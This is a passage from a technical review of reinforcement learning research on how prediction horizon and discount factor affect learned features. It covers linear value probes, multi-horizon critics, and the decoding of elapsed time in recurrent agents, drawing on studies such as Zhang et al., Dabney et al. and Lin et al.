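The calculated errors for 90% aliasing fit the published plot, whose axis runs from 0.20 to 0.45. The last column matters most, because a regression with a constant term has an average $R^2$ of $30/99$ at every discount factor and every level of aliasing. The simulation therefore does not show that random features fit the differences between states less well at long horizons. Zhang and colleagues found a clearer trend without normalisation because the values at $\gamma = 1$ are about 12 times as large as those at $\gamma = 0.8$.

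### Predicting the reward on a single future step

Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, found what looks like the opposite trend. They used a grid of 100 cells in which reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, entering a puddle gives a reward of −1, and moves have partly random results. Each cell had 80 features. A linear model predicted the next features and the next reward for each action, and they chained these predictions to estimate the reward after a long sequence of actions. For random features, the average error over 100 random action sequences fell as the number of steps increased.

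Lehnert and Littman explain that the randomness of the moves smooths out the expected reward over time. The further ahead the model looks, the less there is to predict. The same thing happens with the two lamps from the eigenvector example. A probe with no information, which always predicts zero, gets these root mean squared errors:

| | Step or horizon 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on that step alone | 1.41 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
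| Sum of rewards up to that step | 1.41 | 9.8 | 63 |

The error falls in one row and rises in the other, although $R^2$ is zero throughout. The two studies' results are therefore compatible. Zhang and colleagues predicted sums of rewards and normalised the error, while Lehnert and Littman predicted single rewards and did not normalise the error.

Lehnert and Littman's own bound for value functions grows with the horizon. Let $\varepsilon_r$ be the largest error in predicting the next reward from the features, and $\varepsilon_p$ the largest error in predicting the next features. Then some set of linear weights $\mathbf w$ predicts the value of every state with an error of at most

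$$\frac{\varepsilon_r + \gamma\,\varepsilon_p \lVert \mathbf w \rVert}{1-\gamma}.$$

These are the two conditions of Parr and colleagues, relaxed to allow some error. Even if $\mathbf w$ stayed the same size, the bound would be about ten times as large at $\gamma = 0.99$ as at $\gamma = 0.9$. But the bound is a worst case, and the actual error can be much smaller or even fall as $\gamma$ rises.

The study also trained features to make these reward predictions, which lowered the errors. With only 80 dimensions for 100 cells, the trained features had to treat some cells alike, and they grouped neighbouring cells even though the training data did not include the layout of the grid. In the chain, by contrast, the aliasing was random. If each pair of neighbouring states in the chain instead shared one feature that no other state had, the normalised error would fall from about 0.06 at $\gamma =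 0.8$ to 0.01 at $\gamma = 1$, because neighbouring states have relatively similar values at long horizons. Whether aliasing hurts long-horizon predictions more than short ones therefore depends on which states share features.

### Training PPO critics at different horizons

For their training experiments, Zhang and colleagues used PPO on six simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs per setting. They tuned the learning rates separately for every setting. The critic had two hidden layers of 64 units. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, and the score was the undiscounted return.

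The researchers began with ordinary PPO and critic discount factors of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1. The best discount factor was below 1 in every task. Noise could explain this, since the critic in ordinary PPO trains mostly on sampled returns. They therefore switched to temporal-difference targets, which are less noisy. This improved performance at $\gamma = 1$ in four of the six tasks, but discount factors below 1 still did better.

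Zhang and colleagues next reset the simulator to the same state several times, tried extra actions and averaged the resulting targets, which should reduce noise further. The extra samples did little or no harm at $\gamma = 0.99$, but significantly reduced performance in four of the six tasks at $\gamma = 1$. The critic had not trained on the extra next states, so they took the drop as a sign that the critic generalises less well at $\gamma = 1$.

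The main experiment replaced discounting with the fixed-horizon update, using horizons of 16, 32, 64 and so on up to 1,024 steps. There were two versions:

- In one, the critic had one output for each horizon from 1 to $H$, all sharing the same hidden layers. The actor learned from the output for $H$. An intermediate $H$ usually performed best.
- In the other, the critic always had 1,024 outputs, and only the choice of output for the actor changed. $H = 1{,}024$ was almost always among the best choices.

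The two versions are identical at $H = 1{,}024$. At $H = 64$, the actor uses the 64-step value in both, but in the second version the shared layers must also support 960 longer horizons. If an intermediate horizon were better only because its targets are less noisy, it should be better in both versions. Zhang and colleagues concluded that different horizons need different representations, and that good representations may be harder to learn for long horizons. They also argued that the 1,023 extra outputs did not overload the network, because the critic with $H = 1{,}024$ performed about as well as one that learned only the undiscounted value.

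### Do different horizons need different features?

The experiment is good evidence that the set of horizons a critic trains on affects performance through the shared layers, but weaker evidence that no single representation would work for all of them. The critic's loss sums the squared errors of all outputs with equal weight, so the first 64 of 1,024 outputs contribute only 6% of the terms. Long-horizon values also tend to be larger. Training may therefore have fit the short horizons poorly even if one set of features could have worked for all horizons.

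In simple tasks, one small set of features can closely approximate values across many horizons. In the example with a reward of 1 per step for 1,000 steps, an exact fit at every horizon requires 1,000 features, but the best five leave a root mean squared error of about 1.3% of the root mean square value, measured over all horizons together. This shows that many horizons do not always require a large representation, but it does not refute Zhang and colleagues, because robot tasks are more complicated.

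The study also measured performance, not the features themselves. A direct test would freeze the last hidden layers of the critics trained at $H = 64$ in both versions and fit the same linear probes on the same episodes. If the conclusion is right, the critic with 64 outputs should have lower probe error at short horizons and higher error at long ones.

The scores are also not evidence that the critics learned to track time, because the time step was part of their input. At most, the critics had to learn to combine the time step with the robot's position and speed to predict long-horizon value.

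An intermediate horizon can also be best when there are no features to learn. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that store a separate value for each action at every position and orientation in a grid. They compared ten discount factors, with horizons from 2 steps to infinity:

| Task | Best horizons |
|---|---|
| Collect 40 rewards within 5,000 steps | 16 and 32 |
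| Reach a goal worth 40 while avoiding lava | 32 to 512 |
| Collect a jackpot that disappears after 2,116 steps, and eight small rewards | 128 |

In the first task, the best horizon rose from 16 to 32 steps when the rewards were more spread out. Representation learning cannot explain these results, because the agents used tables. However, the tables list only position and orientation, which leaves out which rewards remain and how soon the jackpot will disappear.

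The same paper gives an example of how the discount factor changes behaviour. An agent at a fork can go left for an immediate reward of 10, or right for rewards of 0, 50 and −50 on the next three steps. The right branch is worth $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$, which is more than 10 only when $\gamma$ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Agents trained at 0.2 and 0.9 go left, while one trained at 0.5 goes right. The agents' features could differ simply because they trained on different states.

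### Later rewards and the actor's features

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether experience from late in an episode improves an agent's features. In theory, an agent that maximises discounted return should multiply its policy update at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, which gives late steps almost no weight. Most implementations leave this factor out. The researchers compared training with and without the factor on two of the robot tasks, Ant and HalfCheetah, at six discount factors each. Leaving it out gave a better discounted return in 8 of the 12 cases.

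To find out why, they built a third agent with two policy outputs on the same hidden layers. One output controlled the robot and was trained with the factor $\gamma^t$. The other was trained with the remaining weight, $1-\gamma^t$, and did not control the robot, so it could help mainly by improving the shared features. This agent did better than the theoretically correct one in all 8 cases and roughly matched the usual method in 5 of them.

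A further test reversed the sign of every reward after the step at which $\gamma^t$ fell below 0.05, which is step 299 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The usual method now did much worse than both alternatives in 10 of the 12 cases, because it trained its policy on late rewards that hardly counted towards the score. The agent with two policy outputs performed about as well as the theoretically correct one.

This design is more convincing than a comparison of horizons because the extra output affects the robot's behaviour mainly through the shared layers. However, it concerns the actor's features, which the critic does not share. The researchers again measured only returns, so the improved features may have represented the robot's movements better without containing more information about time.

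### Learning several horizons at once

One aim of the multi-horizon Rainbow agent in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* was to estimate values under hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after $n$ steps counts for $1/(1+kn)$ of its size. Values at different discount factors can be combined to do this. For $k = 1$, the right combination is a plain average over all $\gamma$ from 0 to 1, because

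$$\int_0^1 \gamma^n \, d\gamma = \frac{1}{1+n}.$$

Predicting value for many discount factors was also a useful auxiliary task, an additional prediction that trains the shared layers. Sherstan and colleagues cite this as evidence that predicting value at many timescales can drive representation learning. The evidence came from scores on Atari games, though, so the improvement in features is inferred. The result also seems to conflict with the PPO experiment, where training on all 1,024 horizons removed the advantage of the shorter ones, but the two experiments used different algorithms, tasks and numbers of horizons.

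Sherstan and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Gamma-Nets* and started from frozen features. Their predictor takes the horizon as an extra input, so a single network covers every horizon from 1 to 100 steps. It was only slightly less accurate than separate networks for each horizon. For horizons that none of the separate networks had been trained on, such as 15 or 70 steps, interpolating between the two nearest networks gave better predictions than the single network did. This result is another reason to probe widely spaced horizons.

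This experiment is one of the few to test frozen features at several horizons, but it compared predictors that used the same features, rather than comparing trained agents with untrained ones. The results therefore indicate that the features contain usable information about value up to 100 steps ahead, but they do not show that this information came from training or that a linear probe could decode it.

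The paper also tests a linear predictor of the speed of a robot arm's shoulder joint, using hand-designed functions of the joint positions and the horizon as features. Its total error was lower than that of separate predictors at three discount factors (for example, 602 against 822 at about 0.967) and slightly higher at 0.99 (273 against 253). Because the features were not learned, this result concerns sharing weights across horizons rather than what agents learn to represent.

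Another possibility is to let the agent choose between horizons. In Sun (2026), in *Representation over Routing*, the agent was a PPO agent that learned to land a simulated spacecraft, with critic outputs for discount factors of 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. For each of these, the agent estimated an advantage, which is how much better an action was than the critic expected. An extra part of the network, called a router, assigned a weight $w_i$ to each advantage $A_i$, and the actor learned from the weighted average $\bar A = \sum_i w_i A_i$. If $z_j$ is the router's score for output $j$, then

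$$\frac{\partial \bar A}{\partial z_j} = w_j\,(A_j - \bar A).$$

When the training objective increases with $\bar A$, moving the router's weight to whichever advantage is currently largest raises the objective, even if the agent lands no better. In five runs, the router at first picked the largest advantage far more often than the 25% expected by chance. It soon put nearly all its weight on a single horizon, and returns remained poor.

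Sun then gave more weight to outputs with smaller prediction errors, but returns were again poor. The output for $\gamma = 0.5$ could now dominate because rewards one or two steps ahead are easier to predict.

The last version trained the critic on all four horizons but let the actor use only the longest. Its worst run was better than that of an agent without the extra outputs, and its results varied less. With five runs per method, the difference in average return was not statistically significant (p = 0.316). Sun had also expected the extra outputs to make the long-horizon advantage less variable, but the data did not support this. The study measured returns and router weights but not the critic's features.

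Samiei and colleagues also combined horizons in their table-based agents. A small network set the weights for ten value tables, and the agent worked through the three tasks in order, with 4,000 episodes on each. Over ten runs, the return stayed between 36 and 40, close to that of the best single discount factors. In the first task, the weights mostly went to discount factors that had done well on their own. This pattern was less reliable in the third task, where the paper reports that four runs settled on good discount factors and five favoured worse ones. All the runs still learned to collect the jackpot. The weights show which horizons were useful for control, but the tables have no learned features to probe.

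### Predicting observations further ahead

In *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, Ratzon and Barak (2025) measured the features directly in networks that learn without rewards or values. In their basic task, the network receives one of $S$ positions in a row and a move of up to $A$ places in either direction, and predicts the new position. They treat $A$ as the prediction horizon. The inputs are arbitrary codes, so they do not indicate which positions are neighbours.

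The researchers trained deep linear networks and measured how many dimensions the last hidden layer used. Their measure was the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the features along their $i$th principal component. It equals 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and $n$ if it is spread evenly over $n$ directions. With short moves, the features had no clear order. With moves of up to half the row, they collapsed onto a simple curve that followed the order of the positions. The move length needed for this grew in proportion to the length of the row.

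Ordinary linear regression partly explains this. When moves are long, neighbouring positions lead to mostly the same new positions, so a few smooth patterns account for most of the relationship between input and output. In a version of the task where the row forms a loop of 100 positions, the paper's simplest estimate of the number of dimensions in the regression matrix falls from 32 at $A = 1$ to 4.1 at $A = 10$ and 1.6 at $A = 25$. Training deep networks favours solutions with few dimensions, so these networks pick out the smooth patterns.

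A longer horizon also increases the amount of training data here. With 100 positions arranged in a row, there are 298 valid combinations of position and move at $A = 1$ and 7,550 at $A = 50$. Ratzon and Barak acknowledge that both the number of examples and the size of the input grow with $A$, and treat this as part of how the horizon changes the problem. For an agent that trains on a fixed number of steps, a longer value horizon does not increase either.

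The effect also appeared in less artificial tasks. In one, a network received an image of a handwritten digit and a number to add, and had to generate an image of the sum. Training with larger numbers gave features with fewer dimensions, from which a linear regression could predict the sum more accurately. These networks also did better on combinations left out of training, although results varied widely between runs. However, in a biologically inspired network trained on the row of positions, the number of dimensions was lowest when $A$ was about half of $S$ and rose for larger $A$.

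Given these results, training on distant outcomes could plausibly make features easier for a linear probe to use, even if the training is harder. But the features encoded positions and digits, and the task had no clock. Value training does less to encourage such an ordered representation, because the agent only needs to distinguish states whose expected rewards differ.

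## Linear probes fitted to trained agents

No published study appears to have fitted linear value probes at many horizons to the frozen features of a trained deep reinforcement learning agent. The closest experiments either keep the horizon fixed and vary something else, such as the stage of training, or vary the horizon but predict something other than value.

### Value functions from earlier and later in training

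Dabney and colleagues came closest in form, because they fitted each frozen representation to many value functions. An agent's policy changes as it trains, and each new policy has its own value function. They call the sequence of these value functions the value-improvement path. Their agents were versions of Double DQN, which estimates a separate value for each action. The agents trained on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames per game, and the researchers saved each network every 2 million frames.

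They then tested how well the last hidden layer of the network saved at checkpoint $t$ could predict the values from checkpoint $k$, for every $k$ from $t-15$ to $t+15$. Dabney and colleagues describe the procedure for each pair:

1. Play the game with the policy of checkpoint $k$ for 50,000 frames, with a 0.5% chance of a random action at each step.
2. Record the frames and the values that network $k$ outputs for them.
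3. Pass the same frames through network $t$ and fit a linear regression from its features to those values, with separate weights for each action.
4. Train the regression on a random 90% of the frames and measure the squared error on the rest.

The horizontal axis of the resulting plot is training time, $k-t$, and covers 30 million frames in each direction. The discount factor is 0.99 throughout, so every target has a horizon of about 100 steps. If the error rises to the right, the features fit the values of later policies less well. The plot gives no information about rewards further ahead within an episode.

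The researchers compared plain Double DQN with four versions that made extra predictions during training. Agents whose features fitted future value functions better usually scored higher in the long run. For each agent, the researchers also correlated each checkpoint's error on value functions 5 to 30 million frames ahead with the average score over the same period. A negative correlation means lower error went with higher scores.

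| Agent | Extra predictions during training | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | None | −0.52 |
| Cumulant values | Values of artificial rewards from a random network | 0.37 |
| Cumulant policies | Game value of policies that pursue those artificial rewards | −0.29 |
| Past mixture | Several estimates of the current value that learn at different speeds | −0.90 |
| Past policies | Game value of the agent's own recent policies | −0.995 |

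The correlations for the two cumulant agents are not statistically significant. The researchers also warn that the quality of the current representation affects both error and score, so the correlation does not show that one causes the other. Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other, and two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other.

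The error curve needs to be interpreted as carefully as a curve over horizons. The error at $k=t$ is close to zero by construction, as it is for any target from an agent's own critic. Values usually grow as an agent improves, which raises the squared error on future value functions even if the relative fit stays the same. The researchers rescaled the errors within each game to lie between 0 and 1, but this does not remove growth over the course of training. Changing $k$ also changes the policy, the states it visits and the mistakes in the network's estimates, all of which a horizon probe can keep fixed. The saved networks would be enough to run such a probe, with $k=t$ throughout and returns over different numbers of steps as targets instead of the network's outputs.

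### A baseline that carries over to horizons

One part of the theory in Dabney and colleagues applies to horizons without any change. Suppose an agent's features fit its current value function $\mathbf v$ exactly. Then $\mathbf v$ is a weighted sum of the features, so the features can fit any other function $\mathbf u$ at least as well as $\mathbf v$ alone can:

$$\lVert \Pi_\Phi \mathbf u - \mathbf u \rVert \le \lVert \Pi_{\mathbf v}\, \mathbf u - \mathbf u \rVert,$$

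where $\Pi_\Phi$ gives the best linear fit from all the features and $\Pi_{\mathbf v}$ the best fit from $\mathbf v$ alone. No stronger guarantee is possible, since the features might contain nothing except $\mathbf v$. Dabney and colleagues take $\mathbf u$ to be the value function of another policy, but it could equally be the same policy's value at another horizon.

In the earlier example with a reward of 1 per step for 1,000 steps, a single feature equal to the value at $\gamma=0.99$ had an $R^2$ of 0.90 at $\gamma=0.995$ and 0.48 at $\gamma=1$. A linear probe on any agent with a perfect critic at $\gamma=0.99$ must do at least this well in that task, provided that the probe has a constant term and is scored on the data used to fit it. An $R^2$ of 0.48 at $\gamma=1$ would therefore be no evidence that the features contain anything beyond the critic's output.

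A horizon probe should include this baseline, which takes only one more regression per horizon, from the critic's output to the target. For an agent like Double DQN, the baseline uses the outputs for all actions. Any improvement over the baseline must come from information in the features that the output layer discards.

Dabney and colleagues also adapt a known bound to explain why the fit to future value functions should matter. If the features can fit every value function along the path to within $\varepsilon$, the policies that the algorithm eventually reaches have values at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ below optimal. At $\gamma=0.99$, this is $19{,}800\varepsilon$, which is so loose that the main support for the probe comes from the Atari results.

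### Learning a new policy from frozen features

Good features should also let a new agent learn with only a linear layer. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) tested representations this way in *Stop Regressing*. They trained DQN agents on Atari for 200 million frames, some with the usual squared error and others with classification losses. They then froze the last hidden layer and trained a new linear layer on top of it by reinforcement learning.

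The classification losses divide the range of possible values, from −10 to 10, into 51 bins. The network outputs a probability for each bin, and its value estimate is the probability-weighted average of the bins. In HL-Gauss, one of these losses, each training target is a bell curve spread over about six neighbouring bins. Features from agents trained with classification losses supported better play than those from agents trained with squared error, and HL-Gauss features did best.

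The result concerns training time more than horizon. A new agent's value function changes as it learns, so the frozen features have to support a whole sequence of value functions, all at $\gamma=0.99$. Farebrother and colleagues interpret the result this way, citing the value-improvement path. In a separate experiment on recorded data, most of HL-Gauss's advantage disappeared when the agents estimated the value of the fixed policy that had collected the data. This suggests HL-Gauss helps mainly with targets that change as the policy improves. Game scores also depend on exploration and how quickly the linear layer learns, so they do not measure how well the features fit any particular value function.

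Classification losses also affect how a value probe works. The bin probabilities are not linear functions of the features, so neither is the value estimate. With only two bins, at −10 and 10, the estimate would be

$$\hat v = 10\tanh(\Delta/2),$$

where $\Delta$ is a linear function of the features. Raising $\Delta$ from 0 to 2 adds 7.6 to the estimate, but raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 2.0. An agent of this kind can have a perfect critic and still show some linear probe error at its own training horizon. The floor from the previous example no longer applies to it either, although the critic's output remains a useful baseline.

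### Probes for the next reward

At the shortest horizon, a value probe only has to predict the next reward. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues tested whether such a probe can indicate how useful a representation will be for control. Their encoders had learned to predict their own future features from 1.5 million recorded Atari frames, in most cases with additional training tasks, but had not been trained as agents. The probe was a logistic regression that predicted whether a reward occurred in a given state. Its F1 score, which is at most 100, penalizes both missed rewards and false alarms.

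The researchers then froze the same encoders and trained Rainbow agents on top of them for 100,000 steps in each of nine games. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level, the encoder with the lowest reward-probe score (52.7) led to a game score of 0.24, and the one with the highest (70.3) led to 0.96. Across the nine encoders with published results, the rank correlation between the two scores comes to 0.93. The paper reports weaker correlations for the probe that predicts an expert's actions, 0.39 or 0.57 depending on how the game scores are summarised. Each probe took 10 minutes to run, and each reinforcement learning run took 8 to 12 hours.

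The ranking had exceptions. One encoder with a probe score of 67.7 reached a game score of 0.83, while another with a probe score of 69.0 reached only 0.58. The researchers also note that the probe cannot rank encoders when the task is too easy. If every step gives a reward, or if rewarded states look completely different from the rest, even an untrained network may do well.

The correlation does not show that information about the next reward is enough for control, because better encoders may be better at every horizon. One encoder trained only to predict its own features partially collapsed and scored 25.9, compared with 57.3 for a version also trained to infer the agent's actions. Collapsed features would probably do badly at long horizons too. Probing the same nine encoders for the 1-step, 10-step and 100-step values would show which horizon best predicts the later game scores.

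### Looking further ahead without a value target

In *Multi-Horizon Representations with Hierarchical Forward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, McInroe, Schäfer and Albrecht (2022) fitted linear regressors to predict positions at several points in the future. Their agent, HKSL, learns to control simulated objects from images. It has several encoders, each of which learns to support predictions of its own features a different number of steps ahead, such as one or three. The researchers trained HKSL and five other methods for 100,000 steps, froze the encoders, fitted the regressors on 10 episodes and tested them on 5 more.

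In one task, the agent moves a cart to swing up a pole, and the probes predicted the coordinates of the cart and pole 1, 5 and 10 steps later. In the other, the agent catches a ball in a cup, and the probes predicted the ball's coordinates 1, 2 and 3 steps later. HKSL's features gave the lowest error in nearly every case, including in tests with changing colours or a moving camera. Encoders from halfway through training showed the same pattern.

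A linear regressor therefore predicted near-future positions more accurately from HKSL's features than from the other methods' features. If the regressor takes the outputs of all of HKSL's encoders as input, as the policy does, it also has more features, which could explain part of the difference. The same problem arises whenever representations differ in size, as in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, where the DQN agents had either a compact layer of rectified units or a larger, sparse one.

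Errors at different distances are also hard to compare. A position 10 steps ahead depends on actions the agent has not yet taken, so it may be harder to predict from any features. A regression from the true current positions and speeds would show how much of the error comes from the motion itself.

HKSL trains each encoder with its own critic, but all the critics estimate the same long-run value, so their horizons do not differ. Each critic's target is the sum of $n$ real rewards and a discounted estimate of all later rewards, with a different $n$ for each encoder. When McInroe and colleagues made all levels share one encoder, returns fell in the three tasks they tested. This resembles the finding of Zhang, Laroche and colleagues that short and long horizons compete for shared layers. But returns could also have fallen because one encoder has less capacity than several, and the experiment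 measured only returns.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used probes to predict moves much further ahead. In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes through a small maze onto target squares. The researchers trained a recurrent agent by reinforcement learning and fitted linear probes to its internal state at each square of the grid. One probe predicted which direction, if any, a box would next move from that square, and was over 90% accurate for moves up to 50 steps ahead.

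This is strong evidence that a trained agent's features can contain linear information about distant events. But the correct answer is the same whether the move is 5 steps away or 45, so the probe shows where a box will go but not when.

A plan like this could still help a value probe. The agent loses 0.1 per step, gains 1 for each box it puts on a target and gains 10 for finishing the level. If $b$ boxes remain and the agent will finish in $r$ steps without pushing any box off a target, the undiscounted value is

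$$v = b + 10 - 0.1\,r.$$

The features also partly predict which squares the agent itself will cross. A linear regressor that takes the whole grid as input could estimate $r$ by adding up those squares. If it does this, a good fit to value would come from a planned route, with no separate count of remaining time. The estimate would be too low when the agent crosses a square more than once. Taufeeque and colleagues also used a value probe to look for separate values for competing plans, but found none.

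### Value probes on robot policies

The closest match to the regression method described earlier is in a study of policies that learned without rewards. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) examines vision-language-action models, which learn by imitating demonstrations and turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The study fitted ridge regressions to frozen features from 1,400 successful and failed episodes. The target at step $t$ was $0.99^{T-1-t}$ for a successful episode of $T$ steps, and 0 at every step of a failed one. This is the discounted return when the only reward is 1 for success.

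The table gives $R^2$ for the best layer of each model.

| Features | New episodes of known tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (robot policy) | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Pi0.5 (robot policy) | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 (general image network) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Robot's own position readings | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fraction of the episode left | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Most of this performance does not depend on learning to control a robot. DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, scored almost as well as the robot policies, and a random projection reached about three quarters of the best score.

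The low scores of the two time baselines do not rule out a step counter in the features. The first baseline uses the fraction of the episode left, $(T-t)/T$, which does not give the number of steps left. This fraction also falls from 1 to 0 in failed episodes, where the target never changes. The second baseline uses the fraction completed, which is 1 minus the first, so it got exactly the same score.

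A separate test rules out elapsed time as the full explanation. Zhang, Nie and colleagues compared pairs of moments whose targets differed by at least 0.2. Both moments in a pair came from the same task and time step, so the probe couldn't use elapsed time to order them. The main probe put 94% of 4,605 pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for shuffled labels.

The features a linear probe uses may reflect the likelihood of success more than the time left until success. Suppose half of the recorded steps come from failed episodes and half from successful ones that last 150 steps. A feature that only indicated whether the episode would succeed would have an $R^2$ of 0.73. Restricting the probe's data to successful episodes would test whether the features also contain the time to success.

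The probes did not always transfer to new tasks. On another set of robot tasks, probes on Pi0.5's features had an $R^2$ of 0.87 for new episodes of known tasks but −0.85 for unseen tasks, which is much worse than a constant guess. A regressor can evidently fit value very well using patterns that hold only for its training tasks.

### Actor and critic features

Agents with separate networks for acting and estimating value have two representations to probe. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives an example in which only one of them needs to track time. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and earns a reward for each part it correctly accepts or rejects. The episode ends after the last part, or earlier if the agent accepts a defective one.

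The actor only needs to know whether the current part is defective. If the agent always decides correctly and earns 1 each time, the value with $n$ parts left is

$$v = \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma},$$

which depends only on the remaining time. The most compact critic would therefore encode remaining time and ignore whether the current part is defective, while the most compact actor would do the opposite. A value probe could succeed on the critic and fail on the actor, even though both networks do their jobs perfectly.

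To see whether trained agents divide the work in this way, Garcin and colleagues trained PPO and two related algorithms on Procgen, a set of 16 games with many generated levels. They measured mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The table shows how the information in PPO's features changed when the actor and critic had separate networks instead of a shared one.

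| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| The discounted return | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two feature vectors come from consecutive steps | −96% | +324% |
| Which level the agent is playing | −20% | +35% |

The critic's features became far more informative about which moments follow each other, while the actor's became far less informative. This fits the assembly-line example, but it does not show that the critic counts steps, because any smoothly changing features would make consecutive moments easier to recognise.

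The actor's features also gained information about the return, even though the actor no longer shared any layers with the critic. Garcin and colleagues traced this to the data, because the agent with separate networks collected observations that were more informative about the return. The critic still influenced the policy through its value estimates. The share of the available information that the actor's features captured did not change significantly. If an experimenter probed each agent only on its own episodes, the actor's features would seem to have improved when mainly the observations had changed. This is another reason to run all agents on the same recorded episodes.

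Mutual information also captures relationships that a linear regressor cannot use, such as the scrambled count described earlier, so these percentages do not translate into $R^2$. Fitting linear probes to both networks, with the same states and value targets, would show how much of the difference remains when only linear relationships are measured.

Such a comparison would need to test on levels the regressor has not seen, because the critic's features reveal more than the actor's about which level the agent is playing, and a regressor could use this to recall the typical return on that level. The other two algorithms, PPG and DCPG, also train the actor's features to predict value through an extra output. A good value fit on their actors would be partly a result of that training, and would not show that acting well requires the same information.

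## Decoding elapsed time and time to reward directly

A value probe detects time only through its effect on expected reward. A more direct method is to keep the frozen features and the linear regression but predict time itself, such as the number of steps since a cue. The regression targets contain no noise, because the experimenter knows the exact time at every step. Most studies of this kind borrow interval-timing tasks from animal research, where the agent must judge, reproduce or wait out a duration. Some fit a decoder, while others infer timing from patterns of activity or from behaviour.

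### Linear decoding from recurrent agents

The closest match to a linear probe for elapsed time is in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents* by Lin, Huang and Richards (2023). They trained 50 recurrent agents, each with 128 memory units, on each of two tasks. In the duration task, the agent receives two stimuli, each lasting 10 to 40 steps, with a 20-step delay between them, and reports which was longer. In the memory task, which doesn't require the agent to judge time, it sees one of two stimuli, waits 40 steps and must then choose the other one.

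After freezing the weights, the researchers recorded 5,000 episodes and fitted a linear regression from the units' activity to the number of steps since an interval began. They fitted it on a random 60% of the recorded moments and tested it on the rest. The decoded time was accurate even during the 20-step delay, when the agent had nothing to time.

This test is easier than it looks. The network gets no input during the delay, and its internal state starts each trial at zero, so its activity should depend only on which of seven lengths the first stimulus had and how many steps have passed since it ended. These combinations give 140 distinct activity vectors, and a random split of 5,000 episodes puts copies of them in both the training and test sets. With 128 weights and a constant, even random features unrelated to time would explain about 128/139, or 92%, of the variance. Fitting the decoder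 on some stimulus lengths and testing it on others would be a stricter test.

Lin and colleagues found that a decoder fitted on correct trials predicted elapsed time equally well on incorrect ones, which they interpret as a dissociation between encoding time and judging it. But equal accuracy is to be expected, because the agent picks its answer at random from the network's output probabilities. For a given pair of stimuli, the activity before the answer should therefore be the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

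The researchers also classified single units using criteria from neuroscience. A ramping cell's average activity rises or falls almost linearly over the interval. A time cell's activity is more informative about time within the interval than 99% of shuffled versions of that activity. Both kinds appeared in both tasks, with more ramping cells in the duration task. In untrained networks, almost every unit qualified as a time cell and none as a ramping cell, so time cells alone are not evidence of learning.

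The critic can explain the ramping cells in the memory task. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 1 after the delay, the correct value rises from about 0.67 to 1 over the 40 steps. This rise is nearly linear, so a linear regression that predicts elapsed time from the value has an $R^2$ of 0.997. A linear probe can therefore decode elapsed time during this delay almost perfectly from any accurate critic's value estimate, whether or not the agent needs to track time to choose correctly.

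Lin and colleagues found support for this explanation when they gave the policy and the value estimate separate networks. The value network developed many ramping cells, while the policy network oscillated and had almost none. However, many of these agents failed to learn the task, so the result applies only to those that succeeded.

### Counters and oscillations

A probe can fail to decode elapsed time from a network that keeps time accurately, because the network's internal clock may measure something else. One example is the recurrent agent in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019), which moves its gaze around a simulated screen. A red flash starts an interval and a yellow flash ends it 10 to 100 frames later. The agent must then wait for the same length of time before looking at a target. It learned to do this almost perfectly,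 including for intervals not in its training.

The researchers summarised the activity of the agent's 128 memory units by its first principal component, the pattern that accounts for most of the variation, rather than fitting a decoder. This component rose after the red flash and fell after the yellow one, returning to its starting level after an interval equal to the one between the flashes. Because a steady rise followed by an equal fall has no linear correlation with the time since the red flash within a trial, a linear probe that used only this component would score zero for elapsed time. After the yellow flash, however, the component gives the remaining wait directly.

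In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), agents watched video frames and had to mark every second, third, fourth or fifth one. A correct mark earned 1 point, and a wrong or missed one lost 1 point. For a target of four, the agent's 256 memory units acted as a clock, with activity that oscillated with a period of four steps. The first principal component of this activity had the same period and explained 56% of the variance. The units with the largest weights on the marking action also had the strongest oscillations.

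This clock measures the time since the last mark. This agent's episodes last 20 steps, and features that repeat every four steps can explain at most 4% of the variance in the number of steps since the start. A sine and a cosine with a four-step period explain 80% of the variance in the number of steps since the last mark. The value function can also fail to reflect this time. A perfect agent earns exactly one point in any four steps, so its four-step value is constant until near the end of the episode, like the 20-minute value of the kiosk.

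The trained agent's clock did not depend on what the video showed. The agent scored 5.00 out of 5 on a blank video and 4.35 on random frames. But new agents trained on blank, unchanging or random frames failed to learn the task, so coherent video apparently helped the agent develop the clock.

### Keeping time through movement

The video agent could not have used its own actions to track time, because both actions advance the video by one frame. When actions change what an agent observes, the agent can track time partly through its environment rather than entirely within its network.

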